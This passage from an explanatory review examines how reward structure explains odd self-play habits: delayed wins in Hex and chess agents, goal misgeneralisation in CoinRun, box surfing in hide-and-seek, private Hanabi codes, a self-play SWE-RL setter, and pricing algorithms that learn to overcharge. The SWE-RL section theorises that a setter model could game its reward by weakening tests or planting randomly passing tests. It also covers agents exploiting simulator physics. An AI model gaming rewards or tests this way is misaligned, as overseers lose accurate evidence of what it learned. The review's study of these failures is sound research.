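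However, a prior that favors the slow move can make an indifferent agent look as if it prefers delay. The table uses the earlier priors of 0.85 for the slow move and 0.15 for the quick one, and assumes that the two moves have equal value apart from the lottery. It shows the lottery penalty at which they receive equal numbers of visits.

| Simulations | c = 1.25 | c = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.21 | 0.011 |
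| 800 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.0009 |

With 800 simulations and c = 1.25, the agent would keep delaying even if the slow move turned 6 wins in 100 into draws. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with larger searches. If the prior causes the delay, the share of wins that the slow move can turn into draws before the agent stops choosing it should fall roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. If the agent's value estimates favour delay, that share should stay about the same until the search is deep enough to correct them.

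An AlphaZero-type agent can't value a slow move above an immediate win, because its search scores the immediate win at 1, the highest possible value. Its value estimates could therefore show a preference for slow moves only when the quick win is several moves away. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that plays without search.

None of the studies of Hex, chess, Go or Stratego discussed so far ran this test on an agent known to delay. Several ran similar experiments, including Braun's, which used discounts to make slow wins worth less in chess. But a discount affects every decision in the game, whereas the lottery affects only the delay under study.

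The *Faster to Life* method in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* penalizes delay much more heavily. It applies to a version of 7×7 Go in which White wins by making any group of stones permanently safe, but success counts as a win only if it comes within a set number of moves. The network predicts White's chance of winning within each limit from 1 to 30 moves. During self-play, the program adjusts the limit, usually to keep White's chances near 50 per cent. The method is meant to produce quick wins, not to find out why an agent delays.

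*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent that kept a habit even when it delayed reward. The researchers trained it in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

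The surplus keys earned nothing, and the detour reduced the agent's discounted return. With the training discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour would cut the value of the last chest by about 5 per cent. But the agent had never had surplus keys in training, so the test shows only how it behaves in an unfamiliar situation. There is no evidence yet that a Hex agent that delays in positions like those from its training would accept a lower return to do so.

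### The same target without self-play

An experimenter can test whether dithering requires self-play by training a network without self-play while keeping a target that gives all certain wins the same value. If the network still dithers, self-play isn't necessary.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations, comes close to this test. It was trained without playing copies of itself or learning from a search guided by its own outputs, but it still dithered, so self-play isn't necessary for dithering.

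The target made even more moves equal than the treatment of forced mates suggests. The researchers divided win probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal ranges and trained the network to predict the right one. The top range starts at about 99.2 per cent, which corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns under the formula they used to convert Stockfish's evaluations. A move that keeps such an advantage without making progress can therefore have the same label as mate in one.

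Dithering may have affected the network's results. The largest network had a rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign when the network is clearly winning, while against programs it has to finish the game. Their other two suggested explanations are differences between the groups of players and tactical mistakes that programs punish more severely.

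The network differs from AlphaZero in other ways that could also cause dithering. It doesn't search or remember its earlier moves, so it may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. Its training positions came from human games, many of which probably ended in resignation, so it may have seen relatively few positions close to mate. The result therefore shows that dithering can arise without self-play, but not that equal values alone are enough to cause it.

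A better test would train two such networks on the same positions and change only the labels of forced mates. One network would learn that every mate is worth 100 per cent, and the other that a shorter mate is worth slightly more. The second would need narrower ranges near the top of the scale, because the original ranges would group mates labelled 100 and 99.9 per cent together. If only the first network dithered, the equal labels would be the cause.

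### Retraining with only the reward changed

The direct test of the reward explanation is to train one group of agents on the plain reward and another on a reward for speed, then compare how many moves each group wastes in won positions. Schmidt and colleagues' opposition game came closest to this test.

Each group should contain several agents trained from different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the random choices in training. When two moves are exactly tied, chance may decide which one becomes a habit. Suppose a plain-reward agent is equally likely to settle on the quick or the slow move in some position. If only one agent is trained, there is a 50 per cent chance of seeing no delay there. With five agents, the chance that none of them delays falls to about 3 per cent.

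Comparing agents trained from different seeds also helps tell the explanations apart. If the plain reward merely permits delay, agents trained with it should settle on different moves, and some should finish promptly. If it favours the slow move because that move is safer, most agents should choose the slow move.

A speed reward gives one group extra information about the length of games, which could also help that group learn the game faster. To reduce this effect, the experimenter can train both groups to predict how many moves remain. Braun's chess network learns to make this prediction, but the program doesn't use it to choose moves. The experimenter should also compare agents of equal playing strength, since a stronger agent may finish sooner simply because it knows more.

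If the delay continues, the bonus may have been too small to affect what the agents learned. The experimenter should therefore try several bonus sizes and check that the value estimates differ between quick and slow wins.

### What an agent learns from its reward

All of these tests depend on distinguishing the reward that trained an agent from the goal, if any, that the agent has learned. The best-known demonstration uses *CoinRun*, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then put the coin in random places.

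The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation. During training, running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward, so the agents had no experience that distinguished the two.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of this failure, because the agent may run into the coin by accident. In another experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental hits by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

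A little variety in training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, the agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese was placed across quite a large area during training.

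More varied levels helped because they included cases where running right did not lead to the coin, and there the two behaviors earned different rewards. More varied positions would not separate fast wins from slow ones in the same way, because AlphaZero receives the same reward for both in every position.

The method can still help to explain the Hex agent's slow move, which formed a bridge. An experimenter could build boards with one quick win and two slow ones, only one of which forms a bridge. If the agent has learned to favour bridges, it should choose the slow win that forms a bridge much more often than the other slow win. If it has no preference among winning moves, its choice should vary from board to board.

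A reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. In training, the reward determines how the network's parameters change, which makes some moves more likely and others less likely. The network ends up with tendencies that earned reward, but nothing in training ensures that it represents the reward or aims at it. Langosco and colleagues likewise write that optimising an objective doesn't guarantee that the trained model will pursue it.

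An agent's behavior can also fail to match its own value estimate. The *CoinRun* agents had a policy, which chose the moves, and a separate value estimate, which helped to train the policy. The value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place with the highest value estimate.

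If this view is right, we can't infer an agent's preferences from its reward formula. An agent trained without a discount might still have learned to finish quickly, perhaps because quick wins were safer when it was weak. An agent trained with a discount might keep a slow habit, as the key collector did.

The argument applies less fully to AlphaZero. During a match, its search scores finished games with the same +1, 0 and −1 used as rewards in training, and it favours moves that lead to higher scores. The reward is therefore part of how AlphaZero chooses its moves, unlike in an agent that plays from its policy alone. But the priors and the value estimates of unfinished games are learned, and they largely determine which move it chooses when the scores are nearly equal.

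### Predicted results

The table shows the result expected if each cause acts alone. Causes can also combine, for example when an agent never learns to recognise useless moves because they don't reduce its reward. "Reward for speed" means retraining with a bonus for quick wins that is large enough for the agent to detect.

| Cause of delay | Forced position | Exact solution | Price on delay | Larger search | Reward for speed |
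|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie in the reward | Plays the quick move | Slow wins, few lost wins | Stops at a low price, unless the prior is lopsided | No change | Delays less |
| Near-tie with a lopsided prior | Plays the quick move | Slow wins, few lost wins | Stops, at a lower price in a larger search | Delays less if the gap in value persists | Delays less |
| Ignorance of the quick win | Misses it, unless the search finds it | Both slow and lost wins | Keeps delaying | Delays less once the search finds the win | Little change, unless the bonus helps it learn |
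| Caution | Plays the quick move | Slow wins that the agent completes more reliably | Stops when the price exceeds the gain in safety | Delays less as its judgement improves | Delays less if the bonus outweighs the risk |
| Learned preference for the slow move | Plays the quick move if it prefers winning to delay | Slow wins, and some lost wins if the preference is strong | Pays up to a limit | Little change until the search corrects the values | Delays less if training overcomes the preference |

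## Other self-play habits traced to rewards

Agents trained against a copy of themselves or a rival develop odd habits besides late wins, and researchers have traced several of these to the reward. This explanation is simplest for the hide-and-seek agents OpenAI trained in 2019 and most disputed for simulated firms whose pricing algorithms learn to overcharge.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The reward did not include any term for boxes or ramps.

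Because this reward arrives at every step, seekers earn more by finding a hider sooner. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the first 40 per cent is a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and no agent earns a reward. If the seekers spot a hider 50 steps sooner and keep it in view, each of them earns +1 instead of −1 on those steps, a gain of 100 points.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to jump in from ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it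 isn't on the ground, and any box it is gripping moves with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Surfing earned the seekers more reward than waiting outside the shelter, so the habit has a reward-structure explanation in the strong form. But the reward didn't guarantee that the agents would find the trick. Fewer of these strategies appeared when the environment was less varied, and agents trained with much smaller batches failed to learn even the ramp defence. The designers could also have removed surfing without changing the reward, by letting agents push only against the ground.

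### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order of rank, and the highest possible score is 25. A player can spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team loses a life when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when it has lost three.

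Two partners can give a hint a meaning beyond its literal one. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of treating "blue" as an instruction to play the leftmost card. "Red" would work just as well, because the rules treat all colours alike. The five colours can be reassigned in 120 ways, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has 119 equivalents that earn the same score. This is a tie among optimal policies, like the one between fast and slow wins. The tie does no harm during self-play, because the partner is a copy that uses the same code.

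In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested how well Hanabi agents play with partners they haven't trained with. They trained 12 agents with SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

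The runs had settled on different codes, as one would expect when a reward merely permits a habit.

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simpler game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because 1 is more than 0.9. But two agents trained separately will choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out without having met.

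Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected score when the two players follow policies π¹ and π². The remedy, called Other-Play, instead maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player at the start of every game, so one player's "blue" may reach the other as "red". A code that depends on particular colours then fails during training, and the agents have to find hints that work under any relabelling.

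The researchers also tried an extra training task, in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. The table gives the average scores.

| Training method | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with Other-Play scored almost as well with familiar partners and much better with strangers. Card prediction helped even more, probably because agents learn to act on facts about the cards instead of a private code. With either method, a designer can influence which of many policies with equal scores an agent learns without changing the reward for the game.

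Other-Play removes only the codes that treat colours differently. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that code, so Other-Play couldn't discourage it, and a partner who didn't know the code would misread the agent's colour hints.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The two agents came from different projects, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so scoring well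 with other programs evidently does not guarantee scoring well with people.

Later work suggests that a convention can outlast the reward that created it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint a playable card's rank to mean "play this". The researchers wanted a partner that hinted colour for the same purpose but found it hard to train one naturally. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint until its training converged, then removed the bonus and trained it for another 24 hours. They then used it as their colour-hinting agent, so the convention apparently survived without the bonus. However, the results varied between runs, which made them hard to reproduce.

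### Bugs that teach nothing

Self-play can also supply an agent with training tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025), one language model plays two roles, setter and solver. The setter plants a bug in a real software project and weakens or deletes some of the project's tests so that they no longer catch the bug. The solver sees which tests have changed and has to repair the code until the original tests pass.

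The solver earns +1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failure. It makes eight attempts at each bug, and the setter's reward depends on the share s that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails automatic checks, for example because it doesn't break any tests;
- −0.8 if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

One success in eight earns the setter 0.775, and seven successes earn it −0.575. The best result is therefore a single success, but the setter can't arrange for exactly one. At most it can control the probability p that an attempt succeeds, and if p is very low, all eight attempts will probably fail. Averaging over the possible numbers of successes gives

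expected reward = 1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)⁸]

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Setter's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |

The setter's reward is highest at p = 0.257, when the solver fails about 74 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues put the best success rate at "around 0.2", where the reward is almost the same. With 64 attempts per bug, the best success rate would fall to about 6 per cent, because the solver would probably succeed at least once even on a very hard bug.

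The setter can reach its preferred failure rate without giving the solver anything to learn. Wei and colleagues describe a test that ignores the code and passes at random with probability p. The solver's successful attempts are no better than its failures, so rewarding them teaches it nothing. Requiring the test to give the same answer every time doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute a seemingly random number from the text of the solver's code, which differs from one attempt to the next. If the setter can't alter the tests, it can plant the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so the solver can't find it.

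A setter with less freedom could pick one kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty, as in Wei and colleagues' example of multiplication with longer and longer numbers. It could also chain tasks and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver succeeds at each task 80 per cent of the time, it completes a chain of six about 26 per cent of the time. Once it improves to 90 per cent, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25 per cent. The solver gets some practice, but only at a narrow range of tasks.

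At first, the setter earns the same reward for an instructive bug as for a random test that the solver passes equally often. But the solver learns from the instructive bug and solves similar bugs more often, so they earn the setter less, while the random test keeps earning reward. Over a long enough training run, the reward therefore favours tasks that can't be learned.

The analysis above is theoretical and does not describe what the setter did. In the experiments, the model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems. Wei and colleagues found that when their prompt only asked the setter to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less from them. Prompts that told the setter to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. The reward probably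 did not cause the trivial bugs, because the setter earns −0.8 for a bug that the solver always repairs.

The setter may not have responded much to the solver's success rate. When the researchers replaced the setter's reward with one that only checked whether the bug was valid, the solver did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy number contains too little information about what makes a bug hard. If so, the setter is unlikely to discover an elaborate way to exploit its reward.

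A more capable setter might, and so might longer training. Wei and colleagues couldn't test this, because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They recommend limiting self-play, keeping the setter close to its instructions and basing its bugs on many real projects. In Go or chess, by contrast, they expect more self-play to keep producing better players.

### Simulated firms that overcharge

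In economics, the best-known habit of this kind is charging too much. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products, each with its own pricing algorithm. The algorithms are separate learners rather than one network playing itself. Each keeps its own value estimates and is rewarded only with its own firm's profit, but like a self-play agent it faces an opponent that is also learning.

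In each period, both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time. A product costs 1 to make. If each firm maximised its current profit given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price.

The algorithms use Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for every price a in every situation s. Here the situation consists of the two prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 values. After each period, the algorithm updates only the value of the price it has just charged:

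new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the value, s′ is the next situation, and the last term is the value of the best price there, discounted by γ. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and γ was 0.95. The algorithms choose prices at random at first and gradually switch to the prices with the highest values. Calvano and colleagues stopped each run once both algorithms' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This typically took hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

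On a scale from 0 per cent for competitive pricing to 100 per cent for monopoly, the algorithms' average profits ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the main experiment, the average was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

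Keeping prices high can be more profitable than undercutting because the algorithms value future profit. In this market, each firm earns about 0.337 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as possible earns about 0.412 for one period. If its rival then charges the competitive price forever, undercutting is worth 0.412 + 0.95 × 0.223/0.05, or about 4.6, at a discount factor of γ = 0.95, while keeping the price high is worth 0.337/0.05, or about 6.7. At γ = 0, only the current period counts, so undercutting is worth more (0.412 against 0.337). The two choices are equal at a γ of about 0.4.

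In this market, a high γ can make a high price strictly better than undercutting, provided that the rival would retaliate. This differs from Hex or chess, where a γ of 1 only removes the penalty for delaying a win.

### Zero discount, no memory and a forced price cut

The algorithms might also charge high prices because they never found that undercutting is profitable. Economists call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable undercut, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains. The paper also proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck in spurious collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "collusive" more loosely, for any price above the competitive level, though it also warns against conflating high prices with collusion.

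Calvano and colleagues ran several tests to tell the explanations apart. In one, they lowered the discount factor, γ. If the algorithms keep prices high to avoid future losses, they should compete once future profits no longer count. The profit gain did fall smoothly, from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at γ = 0.35. That is close to the 12 per cent that can arise only because the competitive price isn't one of the 15 allowed prices.

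As γ fell further towards zero, however, the gain rose slightly, which the theory of collusion does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to a side effect of γ, which also changes how quickly new information replaces old in the table. The test therefore supports the role of patience but doesn't vary patience alone.

They also removed the algorithms' memory of past prices. A firm that can't see what its rival charged can't punish it for undercutting, and the profit gain again dropped almost to the level that the price grid alone could explain. But without memory each algorithm has only 15 values to learn instead of 3,375, so it can discover the benefit of undercutting much more easily. Prices should therefore fall under either explanation.

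John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among Q-learning algorithms that had no memory. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that they traced the result to asynchronous updating, in which an algorithm learns only about the price it charged. An algorithm that tries a low price at a bad moment may record a poor profit and never try that price again. When the algorithms also learned what their other prices would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

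Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those algorithms explored mechanically instead of at random. For example, an algorithm whose values all start too high tries each price until the results are worse than expected. They argue that the algorithms learn genuine collusion when they explore at random.

Their most influential evidence comes from forcing one trained firm to cut its price for a single period and then letting both firms follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response. In most cases, this punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases.

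*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained two algorithms in the same way and suggests a simpler explanation, that they merely drift back to their usual price after a shock. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found that after a small forced price cut, both firms lowered their prices further before raising them again, and they argue that a mechanical return to the usual price would not explain the further cuts.

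Forcing a firm to raise its price helps test whether a price war is a defence against undercutting, because a price rise doesn't take customers from the rival. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that the algorithms responded to price rises with the same price war as to cuts. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), they did so even when they had learned prices below the competitive level. This makes the response look less like a defence against undercutting, but it doesn't rule out genuine collusion, because firms could in principle sustain high prices by punishing every change.

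### The dispute in 2026

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) combined these checks on 1,024 trained pairs, with learning switched off. It reproduced the original result. A one-period price cut triggered a price war and was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. A forced rise to the monopoly price also made the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs.

They then followed each pair's prices from all 225 possible starting situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would return after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had found the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions, but took it as evidence that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. Training did make a return more likely and faster. Algorithms with random tables returned to their earlier prices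 in only 70 per cent of trials and took about 14 periods, compared with 99 per cent and 5 periods for trained ones.

A forced price cut tests only one deviation, a single low price followed by a return to the old strategy. In the most damaging result, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each algorithm's partner fixed and calculated the most profitable strategy against it. Switching to that strategy would have raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both algorithms were already playing their best response in only one pair. The high prices were therefore not the best choice under the algorithms' own reward.

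Calvano and colleagues reported that, with their main settings, both algorithms played best responses in about half of sessions, at least in the situations that arose in normal play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check considered only one price change at a time, after which the algorithm returned to its learned strategy. Such a check can miss a profitable series of changes if no single change is profitable on its own.

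The 17.5 per cent figure is for a partner that has stopped learning. A partner that was still learning might adapt and wipe out the gain. Most of these pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, but when the researchers trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to tell how much further it might fall.

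The pairs also failed with new partners, much as the Hanabi agents did. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured an average price of 0.67 for algorithms that had trained together and 0.13 for algorithms from different runs. A general rule such as "match any price cut" should have worked with a new partner too. The algorithms also did badly against a scripted rival that kept its price high until the other firm undercut it, then competed for ever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of them had undercut it.

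For simple Q-learning, these results favour failed learning as the explanation, although a brief price cut doesn't pay. Failed learning can't explain every case, however. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market. Better learners should find the profitable deviations and bring prices down, but in some runs these algorithms learned high prices at which each firm was playing its best response to the other, so the reward does support high prices in those runs. They also learned much faster than Calvano and colleagues' algorithms.

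*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that Q-learning algorithms stop colluding if they explore enough. This finding doesn't distinguish failed learning from genuine collusion either. More exploration gives an algorithm more chances to learn that undercutting is profitable, but it also makes genuine collusion harder, because a firm can't deter a rival that sets its prices at random.

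It is also unclear how much these findings matter outside simulations. The same review finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and the simulated firms could experiment for hundreds of thousands of periods without going out of business.
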